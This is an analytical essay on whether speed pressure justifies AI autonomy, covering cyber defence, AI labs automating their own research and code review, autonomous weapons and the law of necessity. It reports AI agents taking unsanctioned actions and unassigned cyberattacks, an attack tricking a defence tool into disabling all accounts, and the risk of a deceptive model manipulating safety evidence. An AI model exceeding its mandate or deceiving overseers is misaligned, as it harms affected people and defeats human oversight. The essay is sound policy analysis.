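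Network separation limits where intruders can go from the first machine they compromise. Most office computers need to reach a mail server and a few shared services but not each other, so a firewall can block the connections between them. Cisco, which sells network equipment, recommends placing several barriers one behind another, so that an attacker who gets past one still has to get past the next.

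Limited access rights make stolen passwords less useful. Many companies give every computer the same administrator password, and Microsoft warns that an intruder who obtains it on one machine can control them all. Software that sets a different password on each machine prevents this. Companies can also stop their most powerful accounts from logging in to ordinary office computers, where an intruder might steal their passwords.

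These measures protect a network without anyone having to make a decision during an attack, and they undermine the premise that only a fast response will work. But real networks need some connections, and an intruder may find one that the designers overlooked. He can also steal whatever is on the first machine without spreading further. Hutchins notes that in one attack recorded by CrowdStrike, the thief began taking data within four minutes. Prevention therefore removes much of the time pressure to stop an intruder from spreading, but speed still matters in a smaller number of cases.

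Cost is the main reason companies have not done all this. Old equipment may stop working after an update, and before separating a large network, staff must spend months finding out which machines need to communicate. Executives may find it easier to buy another monitoring product, especially if their insurer requires one. Hutchins describes the result as analysts drowning in alerts, which gives intruders more time.

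### An illustration: 25 minutes against 40

The following example uses invented numbers. An intruder enters one office computer at a company with 2,000 employees and sets off an alert at once. He needs 25 minutes to reach a second machine, and an analyst needs 40 minutes to cut him off. The company could deal with the 15-minute gap in three ways.

| | The intruder at minute 25 | Cost of a false alarm |
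|---|---|---|
| Automatic isolation of one machine | Cut off since minute 2 | One employee offline for about 40 minutes |
| Wide-ranging autonomous agent | Probably cut off since minute 2 | Up to 6,000 working hours |
| Spread blocked in advance | Still on the first machine | The analyst's time |

Automatic isolation disconnects the suspect computer from everything except the security software. If the alarm is false, the employee who uses it waits until an analyst checks and reconnects it. Microsoft says it isolates a device only when its system reaches 99 per cent precision, which means about one isolation in 100 would be a mistake. Even if half of a company's 100 isolations a year were mistakes, its employees would lose about 33 hours in total. Hutchins, who opposes relying on AI defenders, supports this kind of automation, writing that a company can reconnect a machine "but you can't un-ransom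 a network". He notes that most security products for individual computers already include it.

Automatic isolation is protective automation, much like the circuit breaker that pauses a market. Isolating an office laptop usually does little harm, but isolating the computer that runs a hospital's records could do more harm than some intrusions, so a sensible rule would treat the two differently. Microsoft's automatic isolation currently covers only workstations, ends after a limited time and lets staff release a device earlier.

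A wide-ranging agent could also close accounts, change firewall rules and shut down servers. It might catch an intruder whom a fixed rule would miss, such as one using a stolen password from elsewhere. But if it wrongly concludes that an intruder controls the whole network and locks out all 2,000 employees for three hours, the company loses 6,000 working hours, the same as from 9,000 mistaken isolations of a single machine. The agent would have to make such large errors extremely rarely to justify its extra power.

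An attacker may even cause the false alarm on purpose. In a demonstration, a researcher tricked Defender into disabling every user account, including the administrators', according to daily.dev. Broad powers also carry risks when nobody attacks the agent. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes how agents in a routine cyber test in July 2026 took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. Computer Weekly's *Assume autonomy* argues for autonomous defence but warns that "broad, unsupervised action is where risk escalates fastest". It recommends tightly limited actions that staff can quickly reverse.

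If barriers within the network stop the intruder from spreading, the intruder is still on the first machine when the analyst arrives at minute 40. A false alarm wastes some of the analyst's time, but no computer goes offline. However, the barriers also block some legitimate connections every day, and staff must ask for exceptions. The company would probably also use automatic isolation, in case the intruder finds a gap or starts stealing files.

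The company may also be able to keep a person in the loop, because some of what looks like human slowness is the time an organisation takes to approve a decision. Suppose the analyst spends 15 of the 40 minutes reading and checking the alert, and the other 25 waiting for another department's permission. If managers let her isolate a machine without asking, she finishes 10 minutes before the intruder can spread. This would be too slow to stop an attack that spreads in 27 seconds, but fast enough for the average attack in CrowdStrike's figures.

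### Who can slow the attackers

A company with an intruder on its network has a fixed deadline to respond, as a ship's crew does when a missile appears on the radar. Criminals choose how fast to attack, whereas an airbag's deadline is set by the physics of a crash, but one company cannot persuade them to slow down. Criminals and their victims also have no shared interest in a pact, as two armies do.

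Defenders may still affect how fast later attacks become. Hutchins thinks many criminals have not automated the work they do at the keyboard because they already succeed often enough. If so, a company that cuts containment time from 40 minutes to 2 gives criminals a new reason to automate. A barrier gives them much less reason to speed up, because reaching it sooner does not help. Attackers might put more effort into finding ways through, but that depends more on skill and less on the defender's reaction time.

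AI developers have more influence over the pace, because they decide which models to release and to whom. In August 2026, OpenAI slowed development of its Astra model until safeguards were ready, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). On 1 September, it announced that Astra was its first model to reach the "Critical" level of cyber capability under its own safety framework. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that OpenAI planned to release Astra broadly but limit its most advanced cyber functions to a small group of testers. OpenAI said approved defenders would get access later through a programme called Daybreak.

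OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) says that defenders have "a narrowing window to prepare" before attackers use AI widely. Restricted release is meant to let defenders find and fix flaws while most criminals still lack the strongest tools. If it works, it mainly helps with time to exploit, and does little about breakout time for an intruder already inside with ordinary tools.

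The restrictions also affect honest users. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that many defenders had complained that AI models refused their requests. OpenAI warned that Astra's safeguards might mistake legitimate work for misuse. A small hospital or charity that cannot get approval may be left with weaker tools than a large bank. OpenAI regards selling defensive tools as a critical source of revenue (Fortune, 2026), so its warnings about the danger also help to advertise its products. This commercial interest does not make the restriction a bad idea, but it is a reason to want independent evidence of how well the restriction works.

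One developer can delay attackers only until another releases a model that is equally capable and easier to obtain. In July, AISI found that two leading open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released 4 to 7 months earlier. For most of 2025 the gap had been 6 to 10 months. AISI cautioned that open models may take longer to match the latest gains, so Astra's lead could last longer. A few months is enough time for a well-run company to find and patch many flaws, but probably not for a hospital to replace old equipment and separate its network.

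## AI laboratories and the pace of automated research

AI laboratories, the companies that build the strongest AI models, now use those models to help build the next ones. Their deadline is a rival's next model, which may be months away, rather than a missile or intruder that requires a decision within seconds. The slow human step is checking what the machines have produced. The argument from speed therefore applies to human review, since a laboratory that waits for people to check everything may fall behind one that doesn't.

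The feared loop runs like this:

1. A laboratory expects its rivals to speed up their research with AI, so it does the same.
2. Its models produce more code and more experiments than its staff can check.
3. The staff now hold up the work, so the laboratory lets AI do more of the checking.
4. Better models arrive sooner, which gives the rivals a stronger reason to automate.

The third step is tempting because faster AI makes human review the obvious place to save time. Suppose a change to a program takes ten hours, eight to write and two for a colleague to review. If AI cuts the writing to one hour, the change takes three hours. Review still takes two hours, but its share of the total has risen from a fifth to two thirds. Doubling the AI's writing speed would then save another half hour, while dropping the human review would save two hours.

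The loop could still break at any step. A laboratory might automate just to save money, regardless of what its rivals do, or it might respond to a review queue by hiring reviewers or writing less code.

### A promise to pause that depends on rivals

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has had a voluntary policy on catastrophic risks since 2023. Anthropic used to promise not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards, whatever other developers did. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund treat that promise as a commitment to pause and call the 2026 revision the policy's most significant update yet.

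Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), in force from 24 February, makes the promise depend on competitors. It covers "highly capable" models, roughly those that could compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one. Anthropic will delay such a model in two situations:

- It has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. It will then wait until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
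- It has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can make a strong safety argument. It will then wait until its own protections are at least as good as theirs.

Neither promise covers a close race in which at least one rival is careless. Anthropic explains that if one developer paused while others went ahead, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". In terms of the two-player example, it used to promise to stay slow whatever the other side did, and it now promises to stay slow if the others do too or are too far behind to matter. This is reasonable for a player who cannot trust the others. But evidence about every competitor's safeguards is hard to get, and Anthropic has not promised to wait without it.

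Anthropic also wrote that the situation it feared "has not yet arisen". It gave up the unconditional promise because of a forecast about its rivals, much as military planners used forecasts of machine-speed combat to argue for automation. The July version of the policy, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), still has an appendix of commitments related to competitors.

This is good evidence that competition makes a laboratory less willing to stop, even one that presents itself as cautious. It is weaker evidence for the loop's first step, because the policy concerns pausing rather than automation, and a laboratory with no rivals would still want cheaper code.

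### More code than people can read

By May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80 per cent of the code added to Anthropic's codebase, up from the low single digits before February 2025, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. The typical engineer merged eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Anthropic warns that this figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it counts lines of code and ignores their quality. In a March poll of 130 research staff, the median respondent claimed to produce about four times as much with AI as without it, and Anthropic thinks the real figure was somewhat lower.

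Anthropic adds that human code review has become a bottleneck, but it gives no figures for the review queue. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) provides such figures for a mid-sized company that sells customer-support software. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer emailed its engineers a goal of using AI to double their output within twelve months. He measured output by the number of merged pull requests. A pull request is a proposed change to shared code that colleagues can review before accepting it.

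The researchers had records of 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. They compared each developer's monthly output before and after starting to use AI, and filtered out company-wide trends by using colleagues whose AI use had not changed in the same months. Output rose by about 12 per cent when a developer started using the tools and kept rising with use. By April 2026 the average active developer produced 44.3 pull requests a month, up from 21.2 in early 2025. The researchers' main estimate, which allows for trends that affected everyone, is that AI multiplied output by 1.46. Because the developers chose when to start, the size of the effect is less certain than its direction.

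Reviewing did not keep up.

| | Before | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Volume of pull requests | 1 | 3.1 |
| Number of reviewers | 1 | 1.5 |
| Share with any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Share with a written human comment | about 39% | about 21% |
| Share with an automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |

The percentages understate the change because the total grew so much. For every 100 pull requests in early 2025, there were 310 by April 2026, and the number with no human review rose from about 11 to about 99. The median pull request also grew from 35 lines to 61. The typical reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month, but the number they approved without comment roughly doubled.

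The share of the company's code changes that developers later reversed stayed flat, and bug fixes did not become unusually common after AI-written changes. He and colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but note that their measures miss security incidents and code that becomes hard to maintain. They also studied only one company, which had unlimited AI budgets and a public target.

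That target matters for the argument from speed because the pressure on reviewers came from an officer's email, and the same officer could have relaxed it with another. Unlike the response to an incoming missile, the review of a pull request can also wait until Monday. Competition may have prompted the email, but the study doesn't test that.

### When AI reviews AI

At Anthropic, an automated Claude reviewer now checks proposed code changes for bugs and security flaws before they can merge. When Anthropic tested it on past changes, it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind earlier incidents on the claude.ai website. Skilled engineers had missed those bugs, so the tool adds something, but it would have missed the other two thirds. Anthropic also does not report how often the tool raises a false alarm, which matters because a reviewer that objected to every change would catch every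 bug but be useless.

A reviewer built on the same model as the author may miss the author's errors, just as several warning algorithms can make the same mistake if they use the same satellite data.

Claude also grades some of the evidence about its own performance. Anthropic reports that Claude's success rate on the most open-ended coding tasks reached 76 per cent in May 2026, as judged by another Claude. In a separate test, Anthropic asked models what they would have done next at 129 moments when a researcher had gone down a wrong path. A Claude judge preferred the suggestion from Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's strongest models, to the researcher's choice in 64 per cent of cases. To check the judge for bias, Anthropic repeated the test on 127 moments when the researcher had chosen well, and the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20 per cent of the time. This is reassuring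 about the judge's bias, but it also shows how much the 64 per cent depends on having picked moments when people went wrong.

The scaling policy addresses the more serious version of this problem. Anthropic warns that once AI does much of the research behind a risk assessment, a model that is highly capable of deception might have manipulated the evidence. At that stage, the company plans to keep logs of all critical development work and use AI to search them for signs of trouble. A named officer approves the relevant decisions to develop or deploy models, and at least one independent outside expert must review the company's risk report once AI does that much of the research. These human checks can stop a dangerous release, but they are poorly suited to finding a single bad line of code, because Anthropic publishes risk reports every three to six months and its engineers merge code every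 day.

Software companies disagree about how much human review to keep. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) describes one camp that sees human deliberation as the bottleneck and another that wants people accountable at every step. The firm StrongDM has gone furthest, instructing its agents that "Code must not be reviewed by humans." He and colleagues suggest a compromise in which a company sets targets for the coverage and depth of review alongside its targets for output, and decides in advance which changes can go in without a person reading them. The company could then accept a spelling correction on a web page without review but still require a person to read any change to the software that monitors a model in training.

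### Whether the loop can sustain itself

If each better model speeds up research enough to produce the next one even faster, the pace could run away from everyone. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, ask when this would happen without any growth in outside inputs such as staff or computing power. They call it self-sustaining acceleration. In their model it requires

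return to research × effect of capability on research × effect of better algorithms on capability > 1

Each term is an elasticity, the percentage change in one quantity when another rises by 1 per cent. The researchers put the first at about 1 and the third at about 6.5, measuring capability with an index from the research group Epoch AI. The condition then holds if one extra point on the index raises research productivity by at least 15 per cent.

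If a laboratory finds algorithms that need half as much computing power for the same result, the index rises by about 4.5 points. Further improvements are then harder to find, and with these values the laboratory needs about twice the research effort to keep up its pace. An increase in research effort of 15 per cent a point is about enough for the 4.5 points to provide this.

The best available estimate is lower. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than a model from February 2025, when AI gave engineers little or no measurable help. If Anthropic's staff were right that AI had since made them four times as productive, each point raised their productivity by about 9 per cent. The 4.5 points would then raise research effort by a little under half. At 15 per cent a point, the staff would have become about nine times as productive, and Cunningham and colleagues think that even the fourfold figure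 is very likely too high.

The margin depends on the calculation's assumption that algorithms become three times as efficient each year. The paper also lists a 2026 estimate of ten times, which would lower the threshold to about 7 per cent, below the 9 per cent estimate. Research effort has probably also grown faster than the calculation assumes, which would raise the threshold again. The researchers also expect that the effect of each point is increasing. OpenAI reported in July that the share of its research computing power devoted to internal coding work had grown a hundredfold in six months.

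Other limits could slow the loop. Experiments need chips, and a model that proposes ten times as many experiments cannot run them all on the same number of machines. People also still choose most of the research problems. In one Anthropic project, AI agents closed 97 per cent of a performance gap on a safety problem, compared with the 23 per cent that two researchers had closed in a week. But people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the result did not carry over cleanly to full-scale models.

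Automated research can overwhelm reviewers even if its feedback loop is too weak to sustain itself. Reviewers' load doubled at the support-software company, which was not building AI models. Laboratories can also keep shortening each other's deadlines without a self-sustaining loop, because they keep adding chips and staff.

### What one laboratory can slow alone

A laboratory controls its own review rules, training schedule and releases. In August 2026, OpenAI slowed development of its Astra model until safeguards were ready, Axios reported. A laboratory three months ahead of its nearest competitor could spend two months on extra checks and still be first.

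Anthropic accepts that one laboratory could pause immediately, but argues that this would mainly change which laboratory leads. That may be true of a long pause. The argument is much weaker against a few weeks of testing, or against a rule that a person must read every change to critical software. A laboratory that refuses even these measures because of its rivals should be able to estimate how long they would delay its work.

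The effect of a slowdown also depends on what the laboratory slows. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that Elon Musk, whose company xAI is another competitor, responded to the debate by saying that research was unlikely to slow but that companies could keep new capabilities from the public. Holding back a release protects the public from misuse, but the loop continues because staff can still use the model to build its successor. Anthropic's employees had Mythos Preview before outsiders did. To slow the loop, a laboratory would have to limit its own use of the model too.

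### What needs rivals and governments

On 28 July 2026, 1,134 employees of leading laboratories, including chief executives and chief scientists, published a letter called "Pacing the Frontier", according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. Willison later counted 1,324 signatures, including those of Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. They wanted "the option to buy time" (quoted in Reece, 2026) but did not ask for a stop or a pause, according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*.

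Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes laboratories that would each fall behind if they slowed down alone. The signatures don't establish whether this is a prisoner's dilemma or a stag hunt, in which reassurance could be enough for the laboratories to slow down together. Anthropic thinks "the incentive to defect quietly is enormous", since whoever carried on could take the lead. If Anthropic is right, the laboratories need a way to check whether the others have slowed down.

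Verifying a pause would be hard because training runs are far easier to hide than missile silos and use general-purpose equipment. The parties would also have to agree on what triggers a pause, what ends it and who decides. Anthropic says it expects it would slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same.

In September, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, went further than the letter and wrote that laboratories "must slow the pace" at which they improve their models. He gave two reasons: AI had begun to speed up its own development, and OpenAI's agents had carried out cyberattacks that nobody had assigned to them. He thought that an extra year or two, spent on making models safer, could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* sets out his plan:

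1. Each laboratory gives outside evaluators permanent access like that of employees, so that they can check whether it follows its own safety practices.
2. Laboratories in democratic countries agree on common standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
3. Democratic governments seek an agreement with other countries, including China.

Anthropic promised to take the first step alone, and Sam Altman said that OpenAI would do the same. Evaluators could provide the evidence about competitors that Anthropic's policy requires before it promises to wait, though they do not slow anything directly. The second step requires rivals to take part, and some forms of it also require government involvement, because Amodei expects legal obstacles to coordination between competitors.

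Governments can already delay releases. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic suspended two models for several weeks to comply with US export controls, and that OpenAI had to delay the full rollout of GPT-5.6 after officials assessed its capabilities. A limit on research inside the laboratories would be a much larger intervention. President Trump, one of the few people with the authority to impose such a limit, rejected the idea of a slowdown. Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, quotes him making the argument behind the race, that "whoever wins AI wins".

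China's reaction was also hostile. The state-run Global Times called Amodei's proposal an attempt to curb China's AI development, according to Alberto. Amodei wants any slowdown to preserve the American lead, and he supports restrictions on selling advanced chips to China. Preserving that lead makes the plan acceptable in Washington, but it also makes the third step harder, because a government that expects to stay behind under an agreement has little reason to sign it.

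Amodei also has a commercial interest in who sets the pace. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public when Amodei called for a slowdown. A general slowdown could protect a leader's position. Karpf agrees that commercial competition makes the risks worse, but objects to letting the industry regulate itself.

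*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 2026) proposed principles for legislation and listed voluntary steps that Anthropic had taken towards them. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger thezvi objects that Anthropic encourages others to race by racing itself, even if it also encourages them to copy its safety practices. He adds that Amodei concedes a company can set an example on safety from second place. If so, Anthropic could give up some of its lead and keep much of its influence, which would slightly reduce the pressure on its rivals to keep up.

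## Whether a self-made deadline can justify autonomy

Market makers, naval officers and AI laboratories can all make the same reply to the objection. Competitors may have created the deadline together, but one competitor often cannot lengthen it by slowing down alone. They are like spectators in a stadium after the front rows have stood up. Everyone would see just as well if they all sat down, but anyone who sits down alone can't see the match.

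People use the reply to defend three different things: letting a machine act fast today, continuing to build faster machines, and escaping blame when a machine does harm. It is a good defence of the first but a much weaker defence of the other two.

### Acting before the deadline

A man falls asleep with a lit cigarette and wakes to find his flat on fire. The nearest extinguisher is behind a neighbour's locked door. He should break the door down even though he started the fire, because otherwise the building will burn, but he will still have to pay for the door.

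A frigate captain is in a similar position if his government helped start a race in missile speeds. He has to judge the automatic gun by what it will do before the missile arrives, and he can't learn that from the history of the race.

An emergency still justifies autonomy only for the response that has to be fast. A market maker's program must cancel offers within microseconds, but staff can decide the day before how much of the firm's money the program may risk.

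### Building for the next deadline

Although the captain has only seconds to act, the people who buy his ship's weapons have years to decide, and their decisions help set the deadlines that other crews will face. *Is Humanity Risking Disaster?* (Wallach, 2023) describes a conference in The Hague where generals called autonomous weapons essential because combat was becoming too fast even for trained people. Wallach, an ethicist at the Carnegie Council, calls this a trap "we have created". He gives the example of Trident submarines, which could sail under the Arctic ice and so cut the warning of an attack on Moscow to less time than Soviet leaders would have needed to assess it. This made automated retaliation more likely.

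*The International-Relations Argument Against Killer Robots*, a Defense One article by one of the drafters of a 2015 open letter against such weapons, says governments keep building them because each fears that its rivals will gain more from new technology than it does. The United States therefore tries to raise the tempo of combat, and the writer concedes that its competitors "already want" the same ability. This weakens the case for American restraint, since rivals might go ahead anyway.

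If the payoffs in the first two-player table are yearly, a side that goes fast alone gets 4 a year instead of 3, until the other catches up and both get 1. If B needs three years to copy A, then over 20 years A gets 3 × 4 + 17 × 1 = 29 by going fast, compared with 60 if both stay slow. A planner who looks only at the first three years sees a gain of 3, although A loses 31 over the whole period. But if B will go fast from the start whatever A does, A gets 20 by going fast and nothing by staying slow. A's case for building therefore depends on a prediction of what B will do, which A cannot get from the present deadline.

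Wallach thinks defence strategists know their logic is flawed but "do not know what else to do", because they doubt anyone could verify a ban. He offers no survey or interviews to support this. But if he is right, many of the people who build for speed do so because they believe nobody can stop the race.

### The claim that it will happen anyway

Kenneth Anderson and Matthew Waxman, two American law professors, are the best-known defenders of that belief. They argue that autonomy will arrive step by step, whatever governments agree to. A drone first learns to land by itself, then to follow a target its pilot has chosen, then to suggest targets. No single step looks like the decision to build a killer robot, so a treaty has nothing definite to forbid. They think it would be better to make sure the machines follow humanitarian rules.

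Charli Carpenter, a political scientist, answers on the blog Duck of Minerva that no military technology is inevitable, because governments have given up useful weapons before. In 1899 they banned expanding "dum-dum" bullets, which flatten on impact and cause terrible wounds, although Britain had already used them in colonial wars. In the 1990s they banned blinding lasers before any army had used them widely, even though several countries had invested in the technology.

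Some of her readers were unconvinced, and said so in blog comments. One pointed out that the laser ban covers only weapons "specifically designed" to blind, so a laser that blinds people by accident does not break it. Another wrote that the Pentagon had drafted the text. A third thought autonomous weapons were so much more useful than dum-dums or lasers that the comparison was not much help. The third objection identifies a real gap. An army can still fight without dum-dums against an enemy that has them, but it may be helpless if it takes a minute to react and its enemy takes a second.

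The 1987 treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union on intermediate-range missiles is a closer precedent. The two countries scrapped all their ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres, including American missiles in West Germany that could have reached Soviet territory in about ten minutes. Rivals can therefore agree to lengthen a deadline by giving up fast weapons. But inspectors cannot count software as they counted those missiles, and the treaty ended in 2019 after each side accused the other of breaking it.

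Better evidence would come from a crisis in which a country could gain an advantage by breaking an existing rule against a fast weapon that several countries could build. If governments kept to the rule, that would strongly support Carpenter's view. If they obeyed its wording but kept adding software until the human approver had nothing left to decide, Anderson and Waxman would be right.

Armies could check their own records for that second outcome. If operators used to spend 60 seconds reviewing each proposed attack and refused one in ten, but now spend 2 seconds and refuse none, they have lost control even if every update was lawful. Armies are unlikely to publish such figures, so outsiders may have to judge from accidents.

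### Pleading an emergency one helped to create

Under international law, a state that breaks an obligation may not plead necessity if it contributed to the emergency. This is an exception in Article 25 of the articles on state responsibility, which the International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, adopted in 2001. Article 25 otherwise allows the plea if breaking the obligation was the only way to protect an essential interest from a grave and imminent peril, and if it did not seriously harm an essential interest of others. Diamond (2021), in *The Impossibility of Noncontribution*, traces the exception to the principle that nobody should benefit from his own wrong. The rule is only a comparison here, because it applies to states that break an obligation, and most steps in a race break none.

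The International Court of Justice applied an earlier draft of the rule in the Gabčíkovo-Nagymaros case, a dispute over dams on the Danube. Hungary and Czechoslovakia had agreed in 1977 to build the dams together. Hungary suspended its part of the work in May 1989 and later abandoned it, citing dangers to the environment and to Budapest's drinking water.

The Court accepted that Hungary had an essential interest in its environment, but found the danger too uncertain to count as imminent. It also found that Hungary had other options, such as adding gravel to the river and purifying the water, even if they cost more. Talks already under way might have extended some of the project's time limits.

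Those findings were enough to defeat Hungary's plea. The Court added that Hungary could not have relied on a state of necessity even if one had existed, because it "had helped, by act or omission to bring it about". Hungary had signed the treaty after a great many scientific studies. In 1983 it asked to slow the work, mainly for economic reasons, and in 1989 it asked to speed the work up, three months before stopping it.

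The ruling on imminence is also relevant to forecasts of machine-speed war. The Court held that the mere fear of a possible peril is not enough, though a distant peril might count as imminent if it is certain and inevitable. Unlike a missile on the radar, a prediction about combat in 2040 does not meet that standard unless somebody can prove it.

Czechoslovakia responded by building a substitute dam on its own territory, and in October 1992 it diverted 80 to 90 per cent of the Danube's water. It argued that Hungary had left it no choice. According to *Gabčíkovo-Nagymaros Project (Hungary/Slovakia)* (1997), the International Court of Justice's press release on the judgment, Czechoslovakia was entitled to prepare this alternative but not to operate it. The Court ordered Hungary and Slovakia, which had taken over Czechoslovakia's part in the treaty, to compensate each other. Hungary had acted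 first, but that did not fully excuse Czechoslovakia's response.

### How large a contribution counts

The Commission's commentary requires a contribution to be "sufficiently substantial and not merely incidental or peripheral". Arbitration tribunals read this requirement very differently when foreign investors sued Argentina over its response to the 2001 economic crisis. Diamond compares their decisions.

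| Case | The tribunal's view of Argentina's contribution | Did it bar the plea? |
|---|---|---|
| LG&E | There was no serious evidence of one | No |
| Urbaser | Argentina's policies had left it vulnerable, but it could not have recognised a threat of this size | No |
| National Grid | Its policies had created "fertile ground" for the crisis | Yes |
| Impregilo | It had failed for years to control its budget, and it did not matter whether it meant to cause a crisis | Yes |
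| Enron | A decade of its own policies had compounded the problem | Yes, but a committee annulled the decision |

The Enron committee noted that on the most literal reading, any causal link would bar the plea, even if the link was small and the state was blameless. Diamond thinks a state can hardly ever pass such a test, since governments nearly always contribute something to their own emergencies.

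The comparison fails when many parties contribute. If ten trading firms each caused a tenth of a market's speedup, all ten lose their excuse on the literal reading, including a firm that sped up last and only to survive. But if a tenth is too small to be substantial, they all keep it, and nobody is accountable for the race they ran together. The Danube case offers little help because it involved only two countries, and even then the Court did not examine whether Czechoslovakia's own breaches had contributed to Hungary's predicament.

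The Urbaser tribunal considered what a party must have known, and that approach suits a race better. A firm that pays for a faster cable, knowing that others will have to follow, is more responsible for the race than a firm that only keeps up. An exchange is more responsible than either firm if it could end the race with batch auctions but sells speed instead.

Even a valid plea of necessity does not remove the duty to compensate. Hungary accepted that it would have had to compensate its partner even if its plea had succeeded, just as the man in the burning flat has to pay for the door. An army could likewise be right to leave a gun on automatic and still owe compensation to the family of an airman it kills by mistake. If the army helped to create the deadline, lack of time is also a poor excuse for having used a badly tested rule to control the gun.

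### The case against fully autonomous agents

Much of the case for speed has been based on machines that do one narrow task. In *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (2025), Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, consider agents with much wider powers. They distinguish five levels of autonomy.

| Level | What the AI model controls | What people still control |
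|---|---|---|
| Simple processor | Nothing in the flow of the program | The whole program |
| Router | Which path the program takes | How each path works |
| Tool call | How a function runs, including the choice of tool | What functions the program performs |
| Multi-step agent | Which functions to run, when, how, and whether to continue | Which functions exist |
| Fully autonomous agent | Everything, since it writes and runs new code | Nothing |

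Mitchell and colleagues reviewed research, news and marketing material and considered how each step up this scale affects values such as privacy, accuracy and safety. They conclude that risks grow as people give up control, and that full autonomy has no clear benefit to offset them. At the first four levels, developers decide what code the agent can use, so they can, for example, stop it from contacting outsiders. An agent that writes its own code may create breaches they did not foresee. Actions that look safe individually may also cause harm together.

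This argument rests on a literature survey and does not measure how much the risk rises at each level. The claim about benefits also looks weaker now that AI writes most of the new code at a company such as Anthropic. But Mitchell and colleagues define a fully autonomous agent as one that can write and run code "beyond predefined constraints". An agent that writes code in a sealed test environment, for a person to accept or reject, does not meet that definition.

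Adewumi, Alkhaled and colleagues (2025) reach a similar conclusion in *AI Must not be Fully Autonomous*, but they define fully autonomous AI as AI that can develop its own objectives without responsible human oversight. An agent that writes unrestricted code to pursue its user's goal would therefore be fully autonomous by Mitchell and colleagues' definition but not necessarily by this one.

Adewumi and colleagues also cite two opposing works. Liu and colleagues argued in 2023 that AI should become fully autonomous, and Riesen made a moral case in 2022 for autonomous weapons that reliably obey the laws of war. Adewumi and colleagues object that Riesen does not explain how anyone would establish that reliability. Both works predate the paper by Mitchell and colleagues, so neither is a reply to it.

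Supporters of full autonomy hope that it will help explain human intelligence or make up for human irrationality, and some expect very capable AI to help solve problems such as hunger and climate change. Mitchell and colleagues discuss these views and answer that people should keep some control even over AI that could do all this.

None of these hopes depends on a short deadline, so the answer does not deal with the argument from speed. The historical example, the false nuclear alarm of 1980, does not deal with it either. People had time to recognise that alarm as false by comparing different warning systems, while the argument from speed applies when there is no time for such a check.

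### From a reflex to an agent

Adewumi and colleagues distinguish simple reflex agents, such as thermostats, from agents that plan how to reach a goal. Most protective automation is close to a reflex. An airbag has one trigger and one response, so its designers can test it and estimate how much harm a mistake will do.

An agent that chooses its actions is much harder to test than an airbag. With 20 possible actions at each of ten steps, there are 20¹⁰ possible sequences, or about ten trillion, which would take more than 300,000 years to test at one per second. Testers can only try a sample, which may easily miss a rare harmful sequence that an attacker is trying to provoke. The airbag's record is therefore no evidence that a fast agent would be safe, because that record depends on the airbag's narrow task as well as its speed.

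A short deadline alone is not enough reason to use an agent, since a fixed response is usually quicker than a plan. This is true even when physics sets the deadline, as it does for spacecraft at Mars. A radio signal takes between about 3 and 22 minutes to get there, so controllers on Earth cannot deal with a fault within a minute. Spacecraft usually respond to a serious fault by entering a safe mode, in which they stop non-essential work, maintain power and wait for instructions. This gives controllers time to think, much as a trading halt does for investors. Safe mode would not help during a landing, when the spacecraft cannot wait.

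The best case for letting a system make open-ended choices is a situation that leaves no time for a person to decide, has no safe way to pause, and varies too much for anyone to write the response in advance. For example, an attacker's AI agent might break into a hospital's network at three in the morning and change its method each time something blocks it. It would reach the patient records and drug pumps in ten minutes, but staff would need an hour to work out how to stop it. Disconnecting everything would stop the attack but also the pumps. The right response would depend on which patients were using which machines that night. A defensive agent that could work this out in time might save lives that neither a prewritten response nor a person could.

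Even here, the hospital can limit the agent's choices. Managers could let it disconnect any of 400 office computers in any order, but forbid it to touch the 60 devices that keep patients alive. Mitchell and colleagues would call this a multi-step agent, because people still decide which functions exist. It can adapt to the intruder, and testers can at least check every action on the list. The argument for unrestricted choice then applies only to attacks that no combination of approved actions could stop.

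That remaining benefit has to outweigh the harm from new kinds of mistake. Suppose a restricted agent stops 80 attacks in 100, an unrestricted one stops 90, and each successful attack costs £1 million. The extra freedom is then worth £10 million per 100 attacks. If there are 900 false alarms for every 100 attacks, one £10 million mistake among them would cancel the gain. To be 95 per cent confident that such mistakes are rarer than one in 900, testers would have to see about 2,700 false alarms in a row without such a mistake, and attackers would probably have changed their methods by then.

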